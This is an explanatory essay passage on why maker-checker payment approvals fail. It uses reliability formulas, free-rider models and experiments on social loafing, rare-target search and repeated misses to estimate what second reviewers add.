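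The closest thing to a data series on these errors is an internal Citigroup report that Gandel and Franklin saw. It lists 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024, where a near miss means that the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Citigroup declined to comment on the figures. They are valuable because they include errors that never made the news, but they leave out errors that a reviewer stopped before processing and errors where the bank failed to recover the money. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many wrong entries of that size reached a reviewer.

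The decrease from 13 to 10 is too small to show that Citigroup's checks improved. If such errors happened independently at a constant rate of 11 or 12 a year, the counts for two successive years would differ by three or more over half the time. Even a real decrease could have come from makers entering fewer wrong amounts rather than from better reviewing.

Counts from different firms are hard to compare even when an official collects them. Lee found that Korea's five largest exchanges reported 57 hacking and system-related incidents between 2020 and April 2026, but each used its own criteria. Gopax included errors that stopped users from viewing their holdings, while Bithumb counted a system failure only if all users had trouble reaching core services for at least ten minutes.

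Selection may also make later checks look more effective than they are. Reviewers missed both the $81 trillion credit, which was then found through account balances, and the Revlon payment, which was found through reconciliation. But an error that passes both the reviewers and reconciliation may never be discovered, and so would be missing from any list of cases.

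## What a second reviewer adds: the arithmetic of shared errors

Case reports do not give reviewers' detection rates, but simple models can show how much a second reviewer adds under different assumptions. The error rates and costs below are illustrative and do not come from a bank.

Suppose a maker gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a checker and an approver each miss 10% of errors. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so the approver is no more likely to miss an error because the checker missed it. Out of 100,000 payments, the maker gets 100 wrong, the checker misses 10 of those, and the approver misses one of the 10. A third reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the escaped errors to one in a million payments. This is the arithmetic behind adding signatures, and it is correct if the misses are independent.

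### Five levels of dependence

Many engineers who assess nuclear power plants estimate how often one operator will catch another's mistake using formulas from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final edition 1983). Swain and Guttmann considered full independence between a person doing a task and the person checking it "most unusual". They defined five levels of dependence, each with a formula that raises a reviewer's ordinary miss rate, N, when an earlier reviewer has already missed the error. The last column of the table applies these formulas to the payments above.

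| Dependence | Miss rate after an earlier miss | If N = 0.1 | Errors that escape both reviewers, per 100,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

All five formulas have the same structure. At low dependence, the second reviewer in effect repeats the earlier miss automatically one time in 20 and otherwise checks independently. Automatic repetition rises to one time in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. The second reviewer still helps at high dependence, where the pair lets through 5.5 errors, compared with 10 for a checker working alone.

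The analyst has to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two people have similar status, training and responsibilities, or when they act close together in time and place, and choosing the higher level if in doubt. An analyst following this advice would start near the high-dependence end of the table for Ravi and Raj at Citibank, teammates who handled the entry minutes apart. For routine work in which several people check the same task, the handbook recommends a miss rate of 50% for the second checker and no credit for any checker after that.

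These numbers rest heavily on judgement. Swain and Guttmann chose the three intermediate levels because they gave "believable answers" for nuclear plants, and called them interim values. They had earlier tried placing the levels a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from independence to complete dependence. They had no experiment to decide between the two schemes, but dropped the earlier one because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed much too large. Under that scheme, the table's low-dependence reviewer would miss 32.5% of errors instead of 14.5%.

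The 10% miss rate is also the handbook's default for a checker working from a written procedure, with a range of 5% to 50%. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience of weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worse when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, so a bank's checkers may miss more than 10% of errors if only one payment in 1,000 is wrong.

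*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have used the formulas from THERP, the handbook's method, unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to replace the assumed values with measured ones, using students who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated dependence at 20% to 100%, on a scale where the handbook's high level is 50%. But each estimate rests on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student. Each student performed both actions in a pair, so the results describe one person's successive mistakes, not one person checking another.

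The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model that requires the analyst to identify how failure at one action changes the conditions for the next, rather than only judge how much the two actions have in common. For a payment, the analyst would ask what a checker's mistaken approval changes for the approver, such as the wording of the email that requests the final signature.

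### The floor under every extra signature

Assigning a single level of dependence to each pair of reviewers hides the difference between slips and misreadings. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone who fills in a tax return and repeats the work a day later without looking at the first version. By then the person has probably forgotten the sums, so the second attempt is a nearly independent check of the arithmetic. But the person will probably read an ambiguous instruction the same way again, and their handbook assigns high or complete dependence to that kind of error.

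Suppose 20% of payment errors come from a shared misreading that every reviewer accepts, and the other 80% are slips that each reviewer independently misses 10% of the time. A lone reviewer misses all of the shared errors and a tenth of the slips, which is 20% + 8% = 28% of all errors. A second reviewer catches nine-tenths of the remaining slips but none of the shared errors, so 20.8% of errors still get through. A third reviewer reduces that to 20.08%.

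| Reviewers | Errors that all of them miss | If every miss were independent at 10% | Share of the missed errors that are shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 10% | 71% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 1% | 96% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.1% | over 99% |

In general, if s is the shared fraction of errors and m is each reviewer's miss rate for slips, n reviewers miss s + (1 − s) × mⁿ of all errors. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the overall miss rate can't fall below s, which is 20% here.

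In this example, the second reviewer is worth having because they cut the miss rate by about a quarter, from 28% to 20.8%. A third, equally good reviewer cuts it by less than one percentage point, because almost all the errors that reach them are ones that anyone with the same training would accept. Halving the shared fraction to 10%, perhaps by relabelling a confusing field, would cut a single reviewer's miss rate to 19%, which is lower than any number of reviewers could achieve with the old screen.

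Assuming independence becomes more misleading with each added reviewer. With two reviewers, the bank would expect 1% of errors to escape when the real figure is about 21 times higher. With three, it would underestimate the figure by a factor of about 200. Testing might not correct the estimate. If the bank planted mistyped amounts as a test, the reviewers would do as well as the independence calculation predicts, because the test would contain only slips.

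Swain and Guttmann consider a similar problem, in which a technician calibrates three safety devices with the same test equipment. If the technician had an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting each device wrong, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But the technician might set up the equipment incorrectly, which they also put at 1 in 100, and this would affect every device. Swain and Guttmann assume that nine times out of ten the technician would become suspicious when the second device also seemed to need adjusting. That leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three wrong, a thousand times the independent figure. These numbers are again judgements, but the example shows how one shared cause can account for most of the risk even when it is uncommon and people usually notice it.

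The model unrealistically assumes that either every reviewer shares a misreading or none does. In a real office, one reviewer in five might have read the manual, and adding reviewers would slowly raise the chance that at least one of them had. The 20% figure is also invented, and the real fraction presumably varies with the screen and the type of payment.

### When reviewers choose how hard to look

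So far, each reviewer has worked equally hard regardless of how many others there are. Suppose instead that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against the penalty they face if an error escapes. A careful review takes 6 units of effort and catches 90% of errors. Approving without looking takes no effort and catches nothing. One payment in 1,000 is wrong, and if an error escapes, every reviewer who approved the payment receives a penalty equivalent to 10,000 units of effort.

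A lone reviewer who doesn't look faces an expected loss of 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 units per payment. Careful review reduces the expected loss to 1 unit but takes 6 units of effort, for a total of 7. The lone reviewer therefore reviews carefully and misses 10% of errors.

Now add a second reviewer with the same costs, and suppose that neither can see how hard the other is working. Each reviewer's expected cost per payment depends on what both of them do:

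| | Other reviewer is careful | Other reviewer doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| This reviewer is careful | 6.1 | 7 |
| This reviewer doesn't look | 1 | 10 |

A reviewer does better not to look if the other is careful, because the colleague will catch most errors anyway, but does better to be careful if the other doesn't look. So there are two stable arrangements, or equilibria, in which one reviewer does all the work and the other just signs. The pair then misses 10% of errors, the same as a lone reviewer.

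There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both reviewers behave alike. Let q be the chance that the other reviewer would miss an error. Being careful prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong, the other reviewer misses the error and this reviewer catches it. The expected saving is 0.001 × q × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9q units. Being careful costs 6 units, so it is worthwhile only if q is greater than two-thirds.

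If q, the chance that a reviewer misses an error, were above two-thirds, both reviewers would always be careful, and q would fall to 10%. If q were below two-thirds, neither would look, and q would rise to 100%. Their behaviour is consistent only when q is exactly two-thirds. A reviewer who is careful a fraction p of the time misses 1 − 0.9p of errors, and setting this equal to two-thirds gives p of about 37%. Both reviewers then miss an error with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%.

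With two reviewers, about 44 errors escape per 100,000 payments, compared with 10 when there is only one. The reviewers' expected cost falls slightly, from 7 units per payment to 6.67. By the same calculation, the miss rate is 54% with three reviewers and approaches two-thirds as more join.

Swain and Guttmann describe a factory inspection that failed in a similar way. An assembler had to tighten a part to a set torque while an inspector, who was supposed to look up the correct value separately, watched the meter. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value, and the assembler watched the inspector rather than the meter and stopped when told to. Swain and Guttmann counted this as one person's work with no check. An analyst who assumed the inspection caught its nominal 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 10.

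### Published models of redundancy

Economists treat this as a free-rider problem, in which people contribute too little to something that benefits the whole group. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses a system whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort. The person who gains most relative to the burden of effort does all the work. Adding identical people doesn't change the total effort, although the amount that would be best for the group rises. Extra people therefore neither improve nor reduce reliability in this model, as in the equilibria above where one reviewer does everything.

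Varian also considers people who act in turn and can see what the previous person did. The first person may choose to do nothing, knowing that the next will have to make up for it, and reliability is the same as or lower than when everyone acts simultaneously. A bank's approver usually sees that the checker has approved a payment, but not how carefully they checked it, so the simultaneous model is probably closer to a payment queue.

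*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) assumes that each person can choose any level of care and that perfect care would take infinite effort. In its model, every added person makes the others less careful, but the group may still become more reliable. The outcome depends, in effect, on whether each successive halving of a reviewer's miss rate takes more effort than the one before. If it does, reviewers slacken only a little when someone joins them, and the group misses fewer errors. If each halving takes the same effort, the number of reviewers makes no difference, and if each takes less, adding people makes the group less reliable.

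The model with only two levels of effort fails Cheng's condition. A reviewer who checks some payments carefully and ignores the rest spends an average of 3.3 units of effort to reduce the miss rate from 100% to 50%, but only another 1.7 to reduce it to 25%. In real checking, the first reduction probably takes less effort than the second, because a glance at the amount catches an absurd figure, while finding a subtle error may require opening the manual.

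The model's result reverses if reviewers can also choose to glance at a payment. Suppose a glance costs 1 unit and catches 60% of errors. A lone reviewer will now glance, because its expected cost is 5 units, compared with 7 for a careful review. Two reviewers who consider only their own costs will both glance, and together they miss 16% of errors, compared with 40% for one reviewer, so adding the second reviewer now helps.

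The political scientist Scott Sagan made the broader case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, summarises the three mechanisms Sagan proposed. The first is social shirking, which is much the same as social loafing. The second is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks, as a bank might if it raised its payment limits because an approver was in place. The third is common-mode error, in which an added component brings a fault that can disable the whole system. For example, an extra aircraft engine could catch fire.

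Common-mode error in this sense is worse than the floor in the mixed model, because a reviewer who shares a misreading only fails to help, while an extra guard who secretly works for the attackers does harm. Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms and found that common-mode error could make security decline as guards were added, and that shirking wasted effort and made the effect of common-mode error worse. Because the simulation uses assumed relationships instead of security records, it can test whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent but not how often such failures happen.

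Ghaffarzadegan recounts that other researchers disputed parts of Sagan's argument. Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. That objection applies less to payments, because either the checker or the approver can stop a payment alone.

### What makes both reviewers careful

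In the model with two levels of effort, both reviewers will be careful if care takes little enough effort or the penalty for an escaped error is large enough. When one reviewer is careful, care by the other saves only 0.9 units, so it has to take less than 0.9 units of effort. Showing the invoice and the form side by side on one screen might reduce the effort. Alternatively, the penalty would have to rise from 10,000 units to about 67,000.

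Individual accountability can also work, depending on how the bank arranges the reviews. Suppose each reviewer is penalised 10,000 units for approving a wrong payment, even if a colleague stops it. If both review every payment separately, being careful saves each reviewer 9 units regardless of what the other does. Both are therefore careful, and if their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both.

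In the usual sequence, the approver sees only the payments that the checker has passed. Because the checker is careful, only about one in 10,000 of those payments is wrong, and checking carefully saves the approver just 0.9 units. The approver therefore stops checking, and 10% of errors get through. Holding the approver personally responsible has not helped, because there are so few errors left to find. The bank could change this by planting test errors in one of every 1,500 payments and penalising anyone who approves them.

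Varian also considers a negligence rule, under which people who took due care owe nothing after a failure and those who did not must pay for the loss. This rule can lead everyone to make the effort that is best for the group. To apply it, the bank would need more evidence of care than a signature.

These incentives help only with errors that a careful reviewer can catch. If 20% of errors are misreadings that both reviewers share, two fully careful reviewers still miss 20.8% of errors, and punishing them for those misses would not help them identify the field they had misunderstood.

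People also have reasons to be careful that the model leaves out, such as professional pride. Swain and Guttmann note that a checker may take extra care over a novice's work. They reject the idea that being checked makes people so careless that the work would be more reliable unchecked, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work the handbook covers. If a checker catches 90% of errors, the maker would have to make ten times as many mistakes to cancel the benefit.

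Adding a second reviewer can more easily do harm when both reviewers become less careful. If a lone reviewer would miss 10% of errors, two who miss errors independently and at the same rate do worse only if each misses more than about 32%. In the model's symmetric equilibrium each misses 67%, but that figure depends on the assumed costs, and only observation can show how much less careful real reviewers become.

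## Experiments on people who know someone else is checking

In a laboratory, psychologists can plant errors and record every check, so they can measure how much less careful people become when a colleague shares the job. Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin have run several of the experiments closest to maker-checker approval. People put in much less effort in some of these experiments and no less in others. The difference seems to depend a lot on how much of each other's work people can see and whether anyone will look at their own work.

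### Two people watching one system

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, 35 of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system. The system reported the state of a reaction chamber and its own next action, such as reducing the temperature. To check a report fully, participants had to click on two readings, and they had five seconds to start before the report disappeared.

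Some participants supervised the system alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next desk was supervising it too, and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners could not see each other's checks. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those with a partner fully checked an average of 85.

Pairs covered 125 reports, counting a report as checked if either partner had checked it. That is 11% more than one person working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is consistent with either a small benefit or none. The pairs' lead was larger for roughly the first eight minutes and slight for most of the session after that, because people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners gradually checked less.

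Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used an automated system that sometimes made mistakes, unlike the one in the earlier experiment. People who shared the supervision, and expected only their joint performance to count, again made fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person.

A second person can still help even if working in a pair makes each person find 25% fewer failures. Suppose someone working alone would find half of all failures. With a partner, each person finds 37.5%, and if their misses are independent, the pair finds 61%. The loss cancels the benefit only when a lone person would find about 89%, because each partner then finds 67% and the pair also finds 89%. The benefit is therefore most likely to disappear in tasks that one careful person can do almost perfectly. Cymek, Jahn and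 Manzey say that checking an automated system is usually such a task. Comparing the amount on a form with the amount on an invoice is probably another.

Two earlier studies of aviation crews also found no benefit from a second person. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), compared pairs and individuals using an automated aid. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, the pairs were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce or at rejecting its wrong instructions. Mosier and colleagues reported a similar result in 2001. But the 2000 study did not measure how often each person checked the aid, so it cannot show that people in pairs made less effort. Both members of a crew also received the same wrong instruction, which could mislead two attentive people as easily as one.

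### Expecting individual feedback

In the 2018 study, Cymek told another group of paired participants that they would receive feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They monitored the system about as closely as people working alone and found about as many failures. Together, each pair did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already tested this approach with 46 participants and found that it reduced the loss of effort.

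The feedback was due after the task, so it could not have taught anyone to check better. Expecting it was enough to improve their checking. This fits the model in which two reviewers are both careful if each is penalized for their own misses, whatever the other does.

Payment systems already record who approved each payment, which may give bank reviewers some of the same motivation. But the experimenters could give individual feedback only because they had planted the failures and knew who had missed each one. A bank would need to plant test errors too, or have someone repeat a sample of the reviews. It is also unclear from the experiments how long people would stay careful if they expected feedback but seldom got it.

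### Blind and non-blind checks in sequence

Bank reviewers work one after another, unlike the partners in those experiments. *Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) tested both blind and non-blind checks in another simulated chemical plant. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that participants in that study did three jobs at once. One was checking the quality of chemicals, either alone or as the first or second of two checkers.

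In the experiment where second checkers could not see the first checker's verdicts, neither checker put in less effort than people checking alone. In the other experiment, second checkers saw the verdicts of a partner who was nearly always right. They verified the chemicals much less thoroughly than people working alone and missed more of the defects that the partner had overlooked. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for. First checkers kept up their effort in both experiments.

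Pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person, even when the second check was non-blind. In these experiments, a second checker who made less effort caught enough of what the first one missed to make the second check worthwhile. The finding that pairs do no better than one person therefore does not apply to every kind of second check.

Participants in Cymek's 2024 experiments had no competing jobs. They searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among visual noise and similar-looking Fs. They moved a small window over each image to bring part of it into focus. Only one image in ten contained an E, and a coloured frame warned participants if they averaged more than nine seconds an image.

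In the blind experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors saw nothing of the first inspection. In the non-blind experiment, with 57 people, they saw marks where a partner had supposedly found an E. Cymek had actually placed the marks, covering every E in the first 240 images and leaving the nine in the last 80 unmarked for the second inspector to find.

| Average number of Es found, out of nine | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
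|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, average of four sets of 80 images | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Non-blind, last set of 80 images | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

In the blind experiment, pairs found 71% of the Es and people working alone found 40%. Two people who each independently find 40% would find 64% between them, so there is no sign that having a partner made anyone less careful.

In the non-blind experiment, second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. The gap may therefore be due as much to first inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, trying harder as to second inspectors trying less.

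Second inspectors also rarely marked something that was not an E. They averaged 0.4 false alarms over the session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In a bank, fewer false alarms would mean fewer correct payments sent back, but they could also mean that checkers had become reluctant to object.

The non-blind pairs found 67% of the Es in the last set, almost as many as the blind pairs. This is good evidence that a non-blind check can help, but it probably overstates how well real pairs would do. Cymek calculated the pairs' results by combining the Es found by people who had not worked together. Second inspectors saw no marks in the last set, whereas a real partner would have marked about four of the nine Es. Seeing those marks might have led them to search the rest less closely. The blind result does not have this problem, because real blind partners would not have seen each other's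 work either.

In both experiments, pairs spent about twice as long on each image as one person did. Neither included a lone inspector who searched every image twice, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the second person.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) later found a clearer advantage for independent checking. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when matching information than when analysing it, while interruptions made no measurable difference. Checking together differs somewhat from a bank's non-blind sequence, in which the checker may open the maker's form without ever speaking to the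 maker.

### A robot as the first inspector

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also become less careful when their partner is a machine. The researchers asked 42 students to search images of 320 circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. The others received the images after an industrial robot arm had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects. The inspection was staged. The researchers had marked 91 of the 96 defects themselves and left five unmarked, all in the last quarter of the session.

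Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects and missed about 15%, while those working after the robot found 3.3 and missed about 34%. Yet both groups looked at around 90% of each board's surface, took about the same time and gave similar ratings of their own effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a bank could not detect the same loss of attention by measuring how long its checkers keep each payment open.

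Social loafing may not be the cause, however. Students working after the robot had no unmarked defects to find on the first 240 boards, so they may have stopped expecting any. The other students were finding defects throughout. The experiment also had no group working after a human inspector, so it cannot show whether people treat a robot's marks differently from a person's.

Assuming no student removed a correct mark, the robot and student together still found about 98% of all the defects, compared with about 80% for students working alone. Most of the difference comes from the robot's accuracy, which the researchers set, but the students also found two-thirds of the defects it missed.

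### Seniority, trust and a signature already on the form

A second reviewer may also look less closely because they defer to a senior colleague, trust someone who has been reliable, or take an existing signature as a sign that the checking is finished. Any of these could explain a quick approval when an experienced manager with a good record has already signed.

The best experimental evidence concerns trust in the first checker. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), had people check a document for errors after someone else had checked it. According to Cymek, the second person spent less time and missed more errors if the first was highly reliable, but not if the first was less reliable. Spending less time is partly sensible, because a reliable colleague leaves fewer errors to find. It becomes a problem when that colleague misses more errors than usual,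 which Cymek simulated by leaving the last 80 images unmarked.

A colleague's reputation seems to matter less than their visible results. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied people searching ultrasonic images of a copper component for flaws such as cracks and pores. The participants were trainees, researchers and instructors who knew the testing methods, because few qualified inspectors were available. In one experiment, people who expected a second inspector to follow them made as much effort as people working alone.

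In Bertović's other experiment, every participant received an earlier inspector's results, but only some learned that this inspector was highly experienced. Bertović expected that group to make less effort but reports that it performed better. Cymek, summarizing the experiment later, reports no difference in the number of flaws found. Neither account is evidence that a partner's reputation made people careless. But the earlier inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, so participants could see that a second search was useful.

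Expertise is also different from authority. Bertović's participants had little to lose by contradicting an inspector they did not know, whereas a clerk who rejects a manager's payment has to keep working with that manager. According to Cymek, Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008), an interview study in health care, describes a tendency to defer to authority. Such interviews are evidence that deference happens, but they don't measure how many errors it lets through.

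Deference to a superior cannot explain Fratta's approval at Citibank, because he was the most senior of the three. It might help explain why Raj continued after the software's warning, but his misreading of the screen is enough to explain that.

The 2022 experiments come closest to testing the effect of a signature, because second checkers made less effort only when they could see the first checker's verdicts. But those verdicts were nearly always right, so the second checkers were also learning that their partner was reliable. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a signature, which would require showing people the approvals of a partner whose accuracy they could not judge.

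### How far the results apply to bank staff

Most of the Berlin participants were students who had never met their partners, and some received €15 or €20 for taking part. Bank reviewers have more training and may lose their jobs over a serious mistake, which could make them more careful. They also know their colleagues and have had time to decide whose work needs checking. Cymek suspects people would make even less effort in a real workplace, where they might feel less closely watched than in a laboratory.

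The longest session lasted about 90 minutes. In the 2016 experiment, people with partners checked less by the end than at the beginning, but nobody knows whether that decline would continue over months or level off. A bank's checker might also become careful again after catching a colleague's mistake. Second inspectors in Cymek's non-blind experiment may have done so, since they searched a slightly larger share of each image in the last set, where the marks were missing.

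Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they probably are in payments. One in ten of Cymek's images contained an E, and about a quarter of the circuit boards had a defect. If a maker gets only one payment in 1,000 wrong, the checker has much more reason to trust the maker than the students had to trust their partners. The experiments suggest that this trust would make the checker less careful, but they did not test error rates anywhere near that low.

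The students also missed more than half of the Es when they worked alone, so a second person had plenty left to find. A second reviewer adds less when the first already catches nearly everything.

Each E was found by more than one participant, so all of them were findable. The participants also knew what they were looking for, so the experiments are more like a search for slips than like the Citibank case. To reproduce the Citibank error, an experimenter would have to teach both partners the same wrong rule, which did not happen in any of these studies.

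## Experiments on rare errors, repetition and checking by eye

If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a checker handles 100 a day, the checker sees a wrong one about every ten working days. Errors were always more common than that in the Berlin experiments, but psychologists have studied rare targets for two decades in visual search tasks, where people look for a particular object or letter among others. Their findings apply even to a reviewer who works alone.

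### Fewer errors to find, more of them missed

Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and two colleagues described the effect of rarity in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. The share of targets that people missed was about four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in 10% of images or fewer. In a basic search for a letter T among Ls, people routinely miss only 5% to 10%.

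*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found an even larger gap among players of Airport Scanner, a game in which they search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted 27% of their appearances. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted 92%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A curve based only on frequency fitted the detection rates closely, although the items presumably differed in how easy they were to recognise.

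The game results suggest that the frequency of each kind of error matters, as well as the overall error rate. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and a tenth of those errors are gross amounts entered instead of net ones, a checker who handles 100 payments a day will see that mistake about once every 100 working days. Stephen Mitroff, a researcher on the game study, made the same point about mammograms, where any single sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself.

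People who rarely find a target tend to give up each search sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one. They typically find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

Checkers are partly right to want stronger evidence. Suppose a checker notices something odd in 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, then 100,000 payments produce 90 justified suspicions and 1,998 mistaken ones, so about 22 of every 23 suspicions are mistaken. A checker who phones the customer each time will probably start phoning less often, and will then miss some of the 90 wrong payments that looked odd.

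Sometimes people miss a target more because they respond out of habit than because they fail to see it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes searchers who become so used to pressing the button for "absent" that they press it too quickly when a target is there. A bank could catch some of these mistakes by letting checkers withdraw an approval within a minute of giving it.

Training does not remove the effect. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners got better at finding them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied the same problem in breast-cancer screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*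 cites that study for miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists, though some of those cancers would have been hard to see even if they were common.

### What restores detection

Wolfe's group later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and six did not work. The failures included forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The method that worked was interrupting the rare-target trials with bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, but it also led to more false alarms.

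Inspecting the images separately may explain why Cymek's pairs found many more Es than one person did, even though only one image in ten contained an E, while Wolfe's pairs, who searched together, failed. McMullan and colleagues also found that pairs were more accurate when they checked independently.

Bursts of frequent banned objects also helped the airport screeners, who kept their improvement in the fifth set of images, when banned objects were rare again. A bank could copy this by starting each shift with 20 practice forms, half of them wrong, and telling the checker the answer after each one. That one set of images is too short a test to show whether the benefit would last until the afternoon.

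Mixing known cases into the ordinary work seems less promising as a replacement for a second person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding such "catch trials" did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. A bank could still plant errors to measure how often reviewers catch them and to hold reviewers accountable.

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* instead had people pick out the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. Across three experiments with 125 adults in total, this greatly reduced the effect of rarity without any training. The equivalent for payments would be to ask the checker which field on each form is most likely to be wrong. This would be easy to test, and the checker couldn't answer by pressing "approve" out of habit, but choosing a suspicious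 field is harder than comparing letters.

### Showing the same display twice

A person may miss an error by chance, such as by glancing away at the wrong moment, or because the error is easy to miss. A second look should help with chance misses but not much with errors that people consistently overlook.

In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe showed people the same displays twice to test whether they miss targets at random or miss the same ones each time. They asked 20 students to look for a T among Ls in 300 displays, and mixed the repeats randomly among the other trials. Someone who misses 10% of the Ts on each showing should miss 1% of them twice (0.1 × 0.1) if the misses are random, but 10% of them twice if the same Ts cause trouble each time.

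With white letters on a plain grey background, the number of Ts missed twice was very close to what chance would predict. Two further experiments, with other participants, varied the brightness of the letters and used a mottled background. People then tended to miss some of the same Ts twice, particularly the faint ones.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) then tested bright letters that were difficult for other reasons. One experiment crowded some of the letters together, and the second made the Ts and Ls look more alike. In the second, with 18 letters in each display, people missed 41% of the Ts on the first showing and 36% on the second. They missed 20% of the Ts on both showings, compared with the 15% expected if misses were random and the 36% expected if misses repeated whenever possible.

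The researchers estimated the repeating share of misses from where the joint miss rate fell between those two predictions:

(missed both times − random prediction) ÷ (repeating prediction − random prediction)

The averages above give an estimate of (20 − 15) ÷ (36 − 15), or about 24%, for the share of misses that were not random. Calculating the share for each person and then averaging gives about 20%. The estimate was 11% for displays with 36 letters. In the crowding experiment, it was 30% for Ts in a cluster and 20% for the other Ts. Across all the conditions, an estimated 70% to 89% of misses were therefore random.

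These results also give a measured value for the dependence that Swain and Guttmann had to assume. People who missed a T on the first showing missed it again on the second 49% of the time (20 ÷ 41), compared with 36% for all Ts on the second showing. In the handbook's formula, this means automatically repeating the earlier miss one time in five, slightly more often than at the handbook's moderate level of dependence. However, the same person looked both times, and two people might share fewer habits.

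The second look by the same person cut misses from 41% to 20%. A lone inspector who searches every image twice might get some of the improvement that Cymek found in pairs. But half of Wolfe's displays contained a T, so the experiments don't show whether a second look works as well when errors are rare and the reviewer expects to find nothing.

These experiments also don't cover misreadings that the maker and checker share, because every participant knew what a T was and could recognise it once someone pointed it out. Wolfe and colleagues distinguish overlooking a target from decision errors, in which a person looks at the target for some time and classifies it wrongly, perhaps for lack of expertise. A checker who overlooks an extra zero will probably see it on another look. At Citibank, Fratta and Ravi looked at the settings again the next morning and still thought the settings were right,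 because they misunderstood the fields.

Repeated misses need a different remedy, such as changing what the reviewer sees. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, trace these misses to the target itself. Li and colleagues reduced them with a simple guide based on the position of every letter, but not with one that moved people's attention around the display without using those positions. Software that leads a checker through every field might similarly help with small print or a faint decimal point, but it would not help with a field that the checker sees clearly and misunderstands.

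### Comparing by eye and typing again

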